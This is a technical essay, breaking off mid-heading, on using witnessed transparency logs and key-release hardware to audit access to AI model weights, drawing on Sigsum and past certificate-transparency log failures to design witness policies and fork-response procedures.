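### How a policy file groups witnesses

Sigsum's policy format can count several keys as one. A line beginning with "group" gives the group's name, the number of members that must sign, and the members, which can themselves be groups. The words "any" and "all" can replace the number.

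If any one of three witnesses can sign for a group, the operator can show tree A to one member and tree B to another, and the group will have endorsed both trees although each member was honest. Such a group therefore counts as dishonest from the start. If two of the three must sign, the operator needs one dishonest member to get both trees endorsed. If all three must sign, it needs all three to be dishonest, but one offline member prevents the group from signing.

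In Valsorda's ten-operator example, each operator can sign with any one of its machines. Monitors must therefore receive all the cosignatures from at least eight operators, not just one from each.

Nested groups can look demanding and provide no protection. Giulio, in *Policies and web-friendly format*, sketched a policy that accepts either of two combinations:

- two of the witnesses X1, X2 and X3, plus any one of Y1, Y2 and Y3
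- the single witness Z1

Giulio's example policy names seven witnesses, but the operator can show tree A to X1, X2 and Y1 and tree B to Z1. Both trees satisfy the policy, and all four witnesses have behaved properly. Giulio was exploring a file format and called the example exploratory, so this isn't a flaw in a working system. Still, anyone who writes a nested policy should look for two sets of signers that each satisfy it, and count the witnesses they share.

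### A roster of seven

Suppose a developer chooses seven witnesses and requires five of them to sign: two independent directors, an auditing firm, a regulator, a government institute from another country, a rival developer and a paid infrastructure company. If all seven are independent, the log withstands two dishonest witnesses and two absences.

Now suppose that the directors and the auditing firm all answer to the chief executive, who decides whether the directors keep their seats and the firm keeps its contract. One person can then obtain three cosignatures, and 2k − n is also three. The operator can get both trees past the threshold:

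| Witness | Tree A, for the key server | Tree B, for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | signs | signs |
| Director 2 | signs | signs |
| Auditing firm | signs | signs |
| Rival developer | signs | |
| Infrastructure company | signs | |
| Regulator | | signs |
| Government institute | | signs |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The rival and the infrastructure company have cosigned the tree that contains the export, but they see only hashes and have no reason to suspect anything.

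The quickest fix is to raise the threshold to six. Any two groups of six share at least five members, so the chief executive's three witnesses are no longer enough for a split-view attack. Those three could still halt exports by refusing to sign, but the chief executive can halt exports anyway. The main drawback is that exports would stop whenever two witnesses were offline.

A lasting repair puts the three into one group and adds two outsiders, such as a trustee outside the board and a production-grade public witness with no ties to the developer. In simplified form, the policy would be:

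```
log      weight-log-1     (operator's public key)
witness  director-1       (public key)
witness  director-2       (public key)
witness  audit-firm       (public key)
witness  regulator        (public key)
witness  institute        (public key)
witness  rival            (public key)
witness  infrastructure   (public key)
witness  trustee          (public key)
witness  public-witness   (public key)

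group company 2 director-1 director-2 audit-firm
group roster 5 company regulator institute rival
               infrastructure trustee public-witness
quorum roster
```

The log has nine witnesses, but the company group shares one of the seven votes. If the chief executive controls that group and wants two conflicting trees signed, each tree still needs signatures from four of the six outsiders. That makes eight signatures from six outsiders, so at least two must sign both trees, and one dishonest outsider is not enough. A simpler version drops the directors' witnesses and keeps the auditing firm's, with the trustees choosing and paying the firm. The directors can still verify checkpoints on their own machines.

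The roster needs the same test for countries. One country can safely hold two places, and for a US developer the company group and a US trustee already fill them, leaving no room for CAISI, a US rival or Cloudflare. Many developers will find this too strict, since most obvious candidates are American. A developer that accepts three or more US members should tell its overseers that a secret order from the US government could defeat the arrangement.

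### Who decides the policy

Software publishers have found this question awkward. In his exchange with Dahlberg and Möller, Josefsson suspected that users should make their own decisions as circumstances changed, whatever policy he published. He also thought more than 25 lines of policy were too many for a release announcement. Möller wants the publisher's policy to be a strong recommendation, and thinks anyone who changes it should consider running their own monitor.

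For a weight-access log, the overseers should adopt one policy together, and the developer should not be able to change it alone. An overseer can safely be stricter than the common policy. Meiklejohn and colleagues give the example of Chrome requiring one of the cosignatures to come from a witness run by Google, and a regulator could likewise require one from its own witness. An overseer could not safely accept fewer cosignatures than the policy requires or use a different list of witnesses.

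The key server needs particular care because its policy determines whether the weights leave. In Sigsum's tools, a policy file given on the command line overrides the policy named in the key file, and "quorum none" is a valid rule that requires no cosignatures. An administrator who can change how the program starts can therefore turn off witnessing without editing the agreed file. The program's start-up settings need the same outside approval as the policy.

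### Replacing a witness

Meiklejohn and colleagues left changes to the witness list for future research, but the overlap rule covers the main danger, which is that some checkers may still use the old list after a change. Suppose the roster has seven single witnesses with a threshold of five, and the developer replaces r of them at once. The two lists together contain 7 + r witnesses, so a group of five from each shares at least 3 − r members.

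| Witnesses replaced at once | Signers the two groups must share | Dishonest witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | A fork needs no dishonest witness |

A developer that replaced three witnesses in one update could show tree A to the three new ones and two of those that stayed, and tree B to the three retired ones and the other two. It should therefore replace one witness at a time and finish each change before starting the next:

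1. The new witness loads the latest cosigned checkpoint and starts signing, but its cosignature doesn't count yet.
2. The overseers approve the new policy under a new name, and outside members authorise its installation on the key server.
3. The operator obtains one checkpoint that satisfies both the old policy and the new one.
4. Every checker records that checkpoint, switches to the new policy and confirms to the others that it has done so.

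A lost key and a stolen key need different responses. If a witness's only key is destroyed, nobody can misuse it. The threshold can stay at five of the remaining six witnesses, which makes a fork harder, although the log can then withstand only one absence. But a thief can sign both trees, so the overseers should remove a stolen key from every checker's list at once, before they look for a replacement. If nobody knows whether a missing laptop was stolen, they should treat its key as stolen.

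Losing three keys at once would leave four witnesses, too few to approve any export. The developer will want to lower the threshold quickly, but the overseers should first calculate the new overlap. Requiring three of four signatures would tolerate one dishonest witness, while requiring two of four would allow a fork even if every witness were honest.

Old policies remain useful for checking older cosignatures after a policy changes. *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, a bug report by mchack-work, concerns a program that verifies a hardware security device called the TKey. If a witness closes and the program drops it from the policy, verification will fail for buyers whose devices came with that witness's cosignature. The report suggests keeping past policies and choosing one by date.

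An investigator examining a two-year-old export would face the same difficulty, so overseers should keep every policy the log has used. The investigator can't safely choose between policies by date alone, because someone who steals a retired witness's key can backdate a new cosignature. Each stored policy should therefore include the last checkpoint it covers, and the investigator should accept a checkpoint under that policy only if the last checkpoint extends it. Retired witnesses should also destroy their keys.

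## Missing and false entries: what cosignatures cannot show

Suppose all seven witnesses cosign every checkpoint and every overseer verifies the cosignatures. The overseers then know that the log has a single history and that nobody has rewritten the part the witnesses have signed. They don't know whether the operator entered every access, whether the entries are true, or whether the developer keeps another log that no witness has seen. Any of these gaps could hide a theft of weights:

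- An engineer restores a backup of a storage server on a test machine and copies the weights from there. The logging program runs only on the production server, so the log has no entry for the copy.
- Someone borrows an evaluation job's credentials and exports a weight file. The logging program has only the credentials to go by, so it records an access by the evaluation job.
- The developer rents a research cluster that has its own key server and its own log. Every entry in the main log is accurate, but the overseers don't know that the other log exists.

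Adding witnesses would not reveal missing or false entries, because witnesses see only hashes. Mih's draft, *The Checkpointed Local Log*, therefore forbids operators from presenting witnessing as evidence that entries are accurate. *NovaFabric* (2026) is a design for witnessed records of what AI agents do. Its guarantee doesn't cover a run that never entered the log, and whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record.

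### Making the record a condition of access

The strongest remedy is to encrypt the weights and keep the decryption key in tamper-resistant hardware that releases it only for a logged request. An engineer who avoids the log, or anyone who restores an old backup, then gets an unreadable file.

Nobody can tell whether a person who holds both an encrypted file and its key has used the key, so Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, has a device hold the key instead. The device stores the last root hash it received. It decrypts only if given proof that the request is in the log and that the log extends the version with the stored hash.

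With witnesses added, the 02:14 export would go like this:

1. The engineer's job submits a request that names the weight file, the purpose, the approver and the machine that will receive the file. The operator adds it to the log as entry 6.
2. The operator signs a seven-entry checkpoint and collects cosignatures from at least five of the seven witnesses.
3. The job sends the hardware the cosigned checkpoint, the text and salt of entry 6, the inclusion proof (i, k) and the consistency proof from Monday's checkpoint (i, e, k).
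4. The hardware verifies the operator's signature, the cosignatures and both proofs. It also checks that the entry names this file and that nobody has used the entry before.
5. It stores the new checkpoint and marks entry 6 as used.
6. It encrypts the file's key so that only the machine named in the entry can recover it, and sends it.

The last step also prevents some false entries. If the entry names an evaluation machine as the destination, a thief's laptop can't use the key. But the hardware can't verify the stated purpose or detect whether someone deceived the approver.

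Ryan's original design has no cosignatures, and he points out that the log's operator could show the device one branch of a fork and users another. He considered gossip insufficient because the device can't reliably take part in it. His design instead lets anyone send the device a fresh, unpredictable value, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. The device signs the value together with its current root hash, and users check that root against their own view of the log. This detects a fork only after the device has acted on it, whereas a cosignature requirement can block the decryption. A weight-access log should have both, because the signed reply is direct evidence of which tree the device is following.

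When one device holds the decryption key, an attacker has only one target. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, divide the key among several "trustees", a set number of whom must cooperate to decrypt. The trustees are automatic processes that each apply the same test to the log, and the paper suggests that charities or foundations could run them. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols, to verify that if someone learns a secret that an honest user encrypted, and the user can reach the log and verify its data, the user will find the decryption request there. This result assumes that the trustees follow the rules. A user who can't reach the log, or who receives inconsistent data, should assume that a decryption has taken place.

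### Two systems that work this way

*SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) describes a similar system for phone backups. The phone splits its backup key among 40 of the roughly 3,100 hardware modules in the provider's data centres. The user's PIN determines which 40, and half of them are enough to recover the key. To restore a backup, the phone first has the provider log the attempt, and each module releases its share only after verifying an inclusion proof for that entry. The log accepts one attempt per user, or a fixed number such as five a month, so an attacker can't try every PIN.

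The researchers tested SafetyPin on 100 modules that cost $20 each. A recovery involving 40 modules took 1.01 seconds, but the log updates only about every ten minutes, so a user would wait a few minutes on average. They also proposed letting users name outside auditors. The modules would then require those auditors' signatures on the latest state of the log, which is nearly the same condition as a cosigned checkpoint.

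Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a related system, already in public use, that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The user's device encrypts each request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public, append-only log, so a server running unlisted software cannot decrypt it. This is good evidence that a large company can make logging a condition of service, but weaker evidence that a developer could log every access to its weights, because Apple's log gains an entry for each software release rather than for each request.

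### What the hardware must store

Ryan's device stores only the decryption key, a signing key and the latest root hash. Hardware for a weight-access log must store a few more items. The sizes below assume seven witnesses, quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 public keys of 1,312 bytes each, and 55,000 requests a day, each expiring after an hour.

| Stored item | Approximate size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key and signing key | 64 bytes | Releasing file keys and answering overseers' challenges |
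| Size and root of the last checkpoint | 40 bytes | Rejecting a log that doesn't extend it |
| Public keys of the log and the witnesses, with the threshold | 10.5 kB | Verifying checkpoints |
| Numbers of the entries already used | 18 kB | Preventing repeated use of one entry |

The total is under 30 kB. Dauterman and colleagues list a $650 commercial module with 126 kB of storage, so space isn't an obstacle.

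The hardware needs to keep a list of used entries because an inclusion proof never expires. Without the list, someone could present entry 6 again next year and get the key without leaving a new record. The hardware can take the time from the cosignatures, so it doesn't need its own clock to decide when a request has expired. If the developer has several devices, each request must name one of them, or someone could use the same request once at every device. SafetyPin's logged requests likewise commit the user to particular modules.

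SafetyPin also lets the provider start a new, empty log a limited number of times, to save space. Hardware that guards weights shouldn't accept a new log without approval from outside the company.

Small devices may be too slow to check every request separately. Glasklar Teknik's *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* describes a USB device that signs a file only if it receives valid proof that the file's hash is in a Sigsum log. Checking the proof takes 20 seconds or more, depending on the number of cosignatures. At that speed, one device could handle at most 4,320 requests a day. Ryan's device accepts requests in batches. With batching, the hardware could verify a checkpoint's cosignatures once, then check only an inclusion proof of about 25 hashes for each request.

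This depends on the hardware doing what its maker promises. Ryan suggests that an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect could manufacture it jointly. Apple has taken a step in that direction for servers it now uses in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the software on components that could leak user data must be attested through at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors. Outsiders can also examine how the hardware is prepared for use. Apple (2026) published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on management's statement about its controls over the preparation of these servers.

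### How long a request waits

A request has to wait for the next checkpoint and then for the cosignatures. In the table, we again assume that collecting them takes ten seconds.

| | Witnesses sign every ten seconds | Witnesses sign hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 15 s | 30 min 10 s |
| Longest wait | 20 s | 1 h 10 s |
| Longest wait if one round fails | 30 s | 2 h 10 s |
| Rounds in a day | 8,640 | 24 |
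| Average number of requests per round | 6 | 2,292 |

Collecting cosignatures every ten seconds is realistic. In Blauzvern and Dahlberg's *Witnessing for high-traffic log* (2024), Dahlberg described a plan for Sigsum's logs to collect them every five to ten seconds, reasoning that a witness that is online will answer within that time, so waiting longer helps little. Blauzvern, who was working on the software-signing service Sigstore, feared that even ten seconds would be too long for programs that expect a quick reply. For a weight-access log, the main difficulty is that a request every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, would exceed the limits on the free witness lists, so the developer would probably need to pay its witnesses.

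Even a 15-second delay is a nuisance if a job reads the weights thousands of times, but one logged authorisation can cover all those reads. For example, an entry might allow job 4471 to load one weight file on eight named machines, at most 2,000 times, until 18:00. The hardware verifies the entry once, then counts down from 2,000. If the day's 55,000 reads came from 60 jobs, the hardware would verify 60 inclusion proofs instead of 55,000. Hourly rounds would then delay only the start of a job, and the scheduling software could request the authorisation an hour ahead.

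A log that records what each job was allowed to do is less detailed than one that records every read. If a job is authorised for 2,000 reads but needs only 1,900, someone who takes it over can make 100 extra reads without exceeding the limit. Authorisations should therefore have tight limits and never cover exports, each of which needs its own entry.

### Memory, emergencies and outages

The most serious objection is that the hardware controls only decryption. A server that answers customers' questions may keep decrypted weights in memory for weeks. An administrator who can read that memory can copy the weights without requesting a key, and the log will record only that the server loaded them. Weights are also unencrypted during training, and any unencrypted copy made then remains outside the scheme.

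Confidential computing reduces this risk. It uses processors that encrypt their memory and can prove which software they are running. The key hardware could serve only machines that prove they are running approved software with no remote login. Apple's servers have no remote shell or interactive debugging tools for this reason. But in Google's data centres, Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, because someone with privileged access outside the protected part of a machine might still attack it. An AI developer should assume its own servers might be attacked this way too, and shouldn't describe a log of decryptions as a log of every copy.

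Emergency access could also bypass the log. Apple's original servers have no override, even for staff dealing with an outage. Apple points out that criminals such as ransomware operators routinely try to steal administrators' credentials to exploit emergency access. An AI developer could be nearly as strict, because in most emergencies it would need to switch a model off, which doesn't require a key.

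The exception is hardware failure. If every device holding the decryption key breaks, the weights are lost, so the developer will want a backup key. Anyone who has the whole backup key can bypass the log, so the developer could split it among the seven-member group suggested earlier for approving key changes, with any three members able to restore it. Restoring the key should also create a log entry. Möller lists "break-glass" emergency access among the possible uses of Sigsum's witnessed log. If the log is down, the group can sign a paper record and add it to the log later.

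Witness outages could also stop work. If five of seven witnesses must cosign, independent outages would rarely block new entries, but one faulty update might disable several witnesses at once. Servers that already hold the weights would keep running, and an authorisation lasting 24 hours would let a cluster restart during a short outage. Jobs that need a new entry can retry. The client code in Sigsum's *submit.go* polls for a cosigned proof every two seconds and times out after ten minutes by default.

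The developer should accept that a longer outage will stop new jobs. If the hardware released keys without cosignatures whenever witnesses were unavailable, a manager who wanted a secret export could get one by disconnecting the log from the witnesses. SafetyPin similarly halts if an honest module finds a faulty log update.

### Receipts and separate counts

A developer that doesn't yet have such hardware can use weaker checks. One is to let anyone who accesses the weights keep a signed receipt of the kind described earlier. The receipt protects an engineer whom the company falsely blames for an export, but it does little against a thief, who has no reason to keep evidence of the theft.

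If a program issues a receipt before the record is safely on disk, a crash can erase the record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tested a program that issues signed receipts for an AI system's policy decisions. Waiting for the disk raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 receipts a second to 242. A log with 55,000 accesses a day needs fewer than one receipt a second on average, so it can wait for the disk and still have ample capacity.

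Having another party create the receipt is better. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the recipient of an AI agent's action signs the receipt, which then goes into a witnessed log. For weights, an outside storage provider could sign a receipt for each file it serves and send the receipt straight to the auditing firm, so that a thief inside the developer couldn't dispose of it.

Separate counts work on the same principle. Each night, the auditing firm compares the number of reads in the log with the storage provider's own count. The two will differ harmlessly when a program retries a failed read or uses a temporary copy, so the firm will be tempted to allow a margin. Even a margin of 0.1% would allow 55 unexplained reads a day, and a thief needs only one read to take the weights. Counts of data leaving the network have the same weakness, because a thief could send out a one-terabyte file over 100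 days at ten gigabytes a day.

Counts are more useful when they must match exactly. The key hardware could include a running total of key releases in its signed replies to overseers, who would compare that total with the number of releases recorded in the log. Anyone who could administer both systems could falsify both numbers, so different people must control the hardware and the log.

Receipts and counts will not reveal a separate cluster that nobody has mentioned, but an inventory can help. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in its service, and a developer could do the same for every device that holds a decryption key and every cluster that stores weights. An auditing firm could compare the ledger with purchase records and cloud invoices, which is ordinary work for auditors. The developer would need to explain any cluster that appears on an invoice but not in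 the ledger.

### Why someone must read the entries

The hardware will release the weights to a thief who follows the procedure. If an employee with the right permissions logs an export with a plausible but false purpose, every signature and proof will be valid. Only a monitor can notice that the approver was on holiday, or ask the named engineer whether they requested the export.

The monitor can't read everything by hand, because 55,000 entries at five seconds each would take 76 hours. Software can match routine reads to scheduled jobs, leaving people to examine exports, unfamiliar machines and anything that doesn't match. Job-level authorisations make this much easier, because one person could read 60 of them in an hour. Since exports are rare, the hardware could also require the auditing firm's signature on each one, which the firm would give only after someone there had read the entry.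 The firm could then hold a suspicious export until its questions were answered, whereas a monitor that reads the log the next morning can only report the export after the weights have left.

Reading entries carefully doesn't help if the monitor has the wrong ones. The Sigsum project considers its system secure if a monitor can discover every signed checksum that a user would accept. Likewise, the auditing firm must be able to find every entry that the key hardware would accept. Without a cosigned checkpoint, the firm could be reading tree B while the hardware acts on tree A.

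The firm should download every entry with its salt, recompute the root and compare it with a recent checkpoint that has the cosignatures the agreed policy requires. If even one entry is missing, the roots won't match. The firm should then send the hardware a random number, ask for its signed root, and check that it belongs to the same log as the root the firm computed. If the developer blocks the request or withholds any entries, the firm should assume that someone has decrypted the weights and tell the other overseers.

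## Responding when a witness refuses or two histories surface

An alarm about a weight-access log may come from a witness's software, from an auditing firm that can't reproduce a root, or from two overseers who compared checkpoints. Some alarms prove that the operator's key signed two histories, while others mean only that a reply got lost on the network.

### What counts as proof

Two checkpoints with valid signatures, the same size and different roots prove that the log's key signed two conflicting histories, but they don't identify who was responsible. Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate-monitoring service Cert Spotter, explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) that such a pair means somebody has altered the log's contents.

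The operator is badly placed to settle who used the key. A log run by the certificate authority WoSign signed receipts for certificates that it never added. Its operator, replying in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017), named two possible causes, a leaked key and a program error, and ruled out the leak after checking its own servers. The operator may have been right, but outsiders had only its word for it.

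Checkpoints of different sizes take more work. A missing consistency proof may be due to an outage, and an invalid one may come from a bug in the program that builds proofs. An auditing firm that holds the entries can settle the matter:

1. It recomputes the root of the larger log and confirms that it matches the larger checkpoint.
2. It recomputes the root over only as many entries as the smaller checkpoint covers.
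3. If the result differs from the root in the smaller checkpoint, the key has signed two histories.

In November 2020, Ayer used recomputed entries in this way against a log run by the certificate authority TrustAsia. The log had signed checkpoints for 228,935 and 455,962 entries but could not supply a valid consistency proof between them. In *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, Ayer (2020) reported the root that the first 228,935 entries produced, which differed from the root the log had signed.

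If the log is private, the firm can prove the conflict to people who aren't allowed to read the entries by sending them the recomputed root and a consistency proof from that root to the larger checkpoint. The proof shows that the beginning of the larger log has the recomputed root, which differs from the root the operator committed to in the smaller checkpoint.

A witness's refusal is much weaker evidence against the operator than two conflicting signed histories. A 409 reply often means only that the request was out of date, and even a 422 reply, which reports a failed consistency proof, may not be the operator's fault. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, anyone who holds a signed checkpoint can trigger a 422 reply by sending it to a witness with an invalid proof, so the witness should ask the operator for a valid one before accusing anyone.

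An old checkpoint can also look like a fork. McGee (2024), in *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024*, reported that a certificate log sometimes returned an older checkpoint with a smaller size, and suspected that its servers or caches were out of sync. If the newer checkpoint extends the older one, the log still has a single history.

### How Venafi's log forked in February 2017

Venafi, which sells certificate management software, ran a certificate log on Amazon's cloud. On 28 February 2017, Amazon's S3 storage service failed. Venafi wrote a timeline, in GMT, explaining what followed.

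| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:42 | The log signs a checkpoint for 90,155 entries, the last that both histories continue |
| 17:36 | Last successful backup |
| 17:38 | Backups begin to fail, but the log keeps accepting entries |
| 18:42 | The log publishes a checkpoint for 90,167 entries |
| 18:55 | Amazon's automatic scaling shuts down the log's server |
| 22:22 | The log loads the outdated backup and signs a checkpoint for 90,161 entries |
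| 22:23 | The log publishes that checkpoint |
| 22:25 | Venafi notices and stops the server |
| 22:32 | With the right data restored, the log again publishes a checkpoint for 90,167 entries |

Nine monitors, including Cert Spotter, received the false checkpoint during the roughly two minutes it was available. Within two hours, Ayer had posted both checkpoints and the failed consistency proof to a public mailing list (*Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, 2017). He had also noticed that entry 90,160 was no longer the certificate he had recorded there. Google's two monitors missed the false checkpoint because both happened to sample the log just before and just after it was available.

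Venafi published its timeline within a day and a half and later published the six entries missing from the false tree. The false tree's newest entries were all in the true tree too, but four were at different positions. No certificate had disappeared, but no consistency proof can connect two trees whose entries are in different orders.

Ben Laurie, one of Certificate Transparency's designers, argued against removing the log. He thought the log had met the intent of the system if the true tree contained everything in the false one. He added that no log can be perfectly reliable and that removal has serious drawbacks. Software could ignore one bad checkpoint after people had examined it.

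Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team replied that such exceptions would burden everyone who writes checking software. He also worried that the log might have issued a receipt while the false tree was live and then lost the certificate. Venafi said it had issued no receipts in that period. Laurie was right to point out that any log can issue a receipt and fail to honour it, whether or not it has forked.

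Ayer's stronger objection was that the system is attractive because programs can check a log automatically, and the false checkpoint would keep setting off alarms wherever it turned up. Cert Spotter was already rejecting more than 1,000 new entries because they didn't lead to the root it expected. Monitors that never checked roots had the wrong certificates at four positions, and nothing would prompt them to fetch the right ones. He also warned that the operator of a malicious log could show Google a complete tree and other monitors a false one, then blame an operational fault if anyone noticed.

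On 13 March, another failed recovery started Venafi's log with an empty database, and the log published a checkpoint for zero entries. This was technically a stale view, not a fork, because any log is a valid continuation of an empty one. The next day, Chrome announced that it would drop the log from 28 March. In *Upcoming Log Removal*, Sleevi (2017) gave the two conflicting trees as the reason, estimated that the decision affected fewer than 2,000 certificates, and praised Venafi for setting a new standard of disclosure. In May, Messeri (2017) added Venafi's second-generation log to Chrome's list.

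Chrome therefore ended the log without banning the company, and overseers of a weight-access log should do the same after an honest mistake. Software can no longer trust the log's key and tree, for the reasons Ayer gave, but the people who ran the log may deserve another chance, as Laurie argued.

### Twenty-three failures and their causes

Ayer later listed 23 known failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025 in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, and 16 of them were fatal to the log.

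| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate never added despite a signed receipt | 6 | 6 |
| Certificate added too late | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Entry that doesn't match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised private key | 1 | 1 |

He attributes six failures to asynchronous merging, in which a log issues a receipt before adding the certificate, and thinks it probably caused four more whose origin is unknown. Another six came from unsuitable storage, mostly databases that were hard to recover or scale. Two came from fragile configuration and two from cosmic rays. The remaining three came from manual administration, too few resources and a security compromise.

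In the incidents that the slides explain, inconsistent checkpoints had mundane causes. One was Venafi's failed recovery. Sleevi (2016) reported in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that Izenpe, a Basque certificate authority, had used the same key for its real log and a test log. TrustAsia had cloned its production system for a stress test and then mistakenly connected a test server to the real system. Its staff blamed the resulting errors on an overloaded database, which they upgraded. They found the misconnected server about five hours later.

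Kurt Roeckx, an outsider who had been collecting the TrustAsia log's checkpoints, helped explain what had happened there. He found that the bad checkpoint was timestamped less than half a second before a good one. It also listed 228,935 entries, a size the log had passed two weeks earlier. Overseers who keep only the latest checkpoint could not make these comparisons.

Witnesses would have missed the failure that ended the certificate log Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021 Cert Spotter reported that the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not produce the root in its signed checkpoint. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn and found that changing one bit produced the hash in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit before the log signed the checkpoint. All the checkpoints agreed with one another, so only someone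 who recomputed the root from the entries could have noticed the error.

The operator couldn't repair the log, because that would have meant finding an entry that hashed to the altered value. But Ayer recalled that the operator of an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, could correct the entries it was serving so that they matched the signed tree.

The overseers of a private log could handle a flipped bit more leniently by recording an exception for the affected entry. A dishonest developer could not use this to substitute a false entry, because finding another text whose hash is within one bit of the signed value would take about 2²⁴⁸ attempts. But the key hardware would reject an inclusion proof for that entry, so either its software would need the same exception or the log would have to be restarted.

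Accidents have continued since Ayer's count. In April 2026, *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) described a damaged index in a log run by the certificate authority Sectigo. An earlier outage probably caused the damage, and the rebuilt index then showed signs of damage too.

### What the record says about deliberate attacks

Accidents will probably cause most alarms about a weight-access log too. The log will run on the same kinds of servers, and its staff will restore backups and clone test systems. The record is much weaker evidence that deliberate forks are rare, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed, and a fork aimed at one victim is the hardest to notice. The sample is also so small that even if 63% of forks were deliberate, a sample of three would contain only accidents about one time in twenty.

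A certificate log's operator usually gains nothing from forking the log, but an AI developer may want to hide a theft. The overseers therefore have to examine the evidence in each case.

| Clue | Suggests an accident | Suggests concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The same entries in a different order, or some missing from one tree | Conflicting records of one event, such as an export and a routine read at 02:14 |
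| Audience | Whoever asked at that moment got the false tree | The same overseer got it every time |
| Duration | Minutes or hours, until staff noticed | Weeks, with new entries in both trees |
| Outside records | A cloud provider confirms an outage at that time | Only the developer's own records support its account |

An insider could wait for a real outage and fork the log then, so a convincing technical explanation is no reason to skip comparing the entries.

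According to Google Chrome's rules for log operators, Chrome cannot distinguish deliberate violations from accidental ones, so it treats serious ones as having the highest severity and retires the log. The web can tolerate this because certificates carry receipts from several logs, although Let's Encrypt (2025) points out that losing one is still disruptive. An AI developer has only one log for its weights, and its staff will still need access to those weights the next day.

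### A procedure for a log that has to continue

If two histories surface, the overseers should act in this order:

1. Whoever finds the conflict saves both checkpoints exactly as received, with their signatures, cosignatures, proofs and times of arrival.
2. That party's software sends copies to every witness and overseer before anyone asks the developer for an explanation.
3. The witnesses stop cosigning, and the operator stops signing.
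4. The auditing firm compares the entries behind the two roots.
5. The overseers decide which uses of the weights may continue.
6. The log restarts under a new name and key, with both old histories recorded in its first entry.

Witnesses can freeze the log without the developer's cooperation. If five of seven must cosign, any three can freeze it by refusing. Their software should refuse automatically when it receives two validly signed checkpoints with the same size and different roots. A rival can't abuse this rule, because forging such a pair requires the operator's key. A thief who has the key could trigger a freeze, but the log should be frozen if the key is stolen. People should decide whether weaker evidence justifies a freeze.

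Record-keeping must continue while signatures are frozen. The developer's programs should keep writing entries to disk and sending copies to the auditing firm, which can add them to the new log later.

To compare the trees, the firm starts at the top and follows whichever branch has different hashes. In a log of 20 million entries, it reaches the first disagreement in about 25 steps. It then has to check every later entry, because entries can move without disappearing, as they did in Venafi's log. If the developer can't produce the text behind one of the roots, the overseers should assume that the missing entries record a theft.

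The decision about access should follow a table that everyone has agreed in advance, such as this one:

| Evidence | Exports | New jobs | Models already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated request, and a corrected one succeeds | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Consistency proof fails or doesn't arrive within an hour | Stop | Continue while five witnesses still sign | Continue |
| Two signed histories | Stop | Only with the emergency group's approval | Continue, with closer checks on outgoing data |
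| The comparison reveals a hidden export | Stop | Stop until the developer has replaced the decryption keys | The overseers and the regulator decide |

The emergency group is the seven-member body suggested earlier for approving key changes. Stopping models that already serve customers would be expensive and wouldn't recover a stolen copy, so a fork alone doesn't justify it. Replacing the decryption keys doesn't recover a copy either, but it prevents a thief from unlocking encrypted files by obtaining a key release later.

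Certificate logs offer a precedent for putting the record ahead of convenience. Chrome's policy encourages operators in difficulty to prioritise adding existing entries promptly over accepting new ones. DigiCert, a certificate authority, followed that advice in April 2025 by turning off submissions to its log Yeti2025 when the log fell behind. Blevins later announced that the log was accepting submissions again because things looked stable (*DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*, 2025). Ayer replied that he was still getting errors, and DigiCert turned submissions off again within 40 minutes of the announcement. It reopened the log three days later, after Chrome's team raised no objection. A developer should likewise need the overseers' agreement before it resumes exports.

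### Starting again without losing either history

Ayer told TrustAsia that it would have to rebuild its log with a new key. IPng Networks did something similar in September 2025, when a software bug put wrong data into its log halloumi2026h2 and it opened a replacement called halloumi2026h2a. For a weight-access log, the first entry of the replacement might contain:

```
log              weight-log-2
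replaces         weight-log-1
last agreed      6 entries, root H(k, i), signed Monday
history A        7 entries, root H(k, H(i, e)), with signatures
history B        7 entries, root H(k, H(i, r)), with signatures
report           hash of the overseers' findings
```

Recording both histories prevents the developer from choosing the one it prefers and calling the other a glitch. If either tree has grown since the conflict, the entry should also include that tree's latest checkpoint. The auditing firm then copies in every access recorded during the freeze and every entry found in only one tree, marked with the tree it came from.

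The overseers should compute the last agreed checkpoint themselves. In Venafi's case, people first thought the 18:42 checkpoint was the last good one, until Ayer showed that it belonged to one side of the fork and that the last checkpoint both sides shared was from 16:42.

Witnesses will treat the replacement as a new log, so they should load its first checkpoint by hand after checking that entry. The key hardware needs the new log's public key, installed with outside approval, and must permanently refuse the old one. Similarly, Chrome keeps a private list of rejected logs so that nobody can bring their keys back into use.

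If someone may have stolen the old key, the overseers also have to decide how much of the old log to trust. DeBlasio (2023) explained in *"at least one SCT from non-Retired log" requirement* that Chrome assumes nothing about the integrity of a retired log, even before its retirement date, because nobody may know exactly when a key leaked. But the overseers can keep relying on the log up to the last agreed checkpoint with enough cosignatures, because a thief with only the operator's key can't alter history that five witnesses have already signed.

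### Who tells whom

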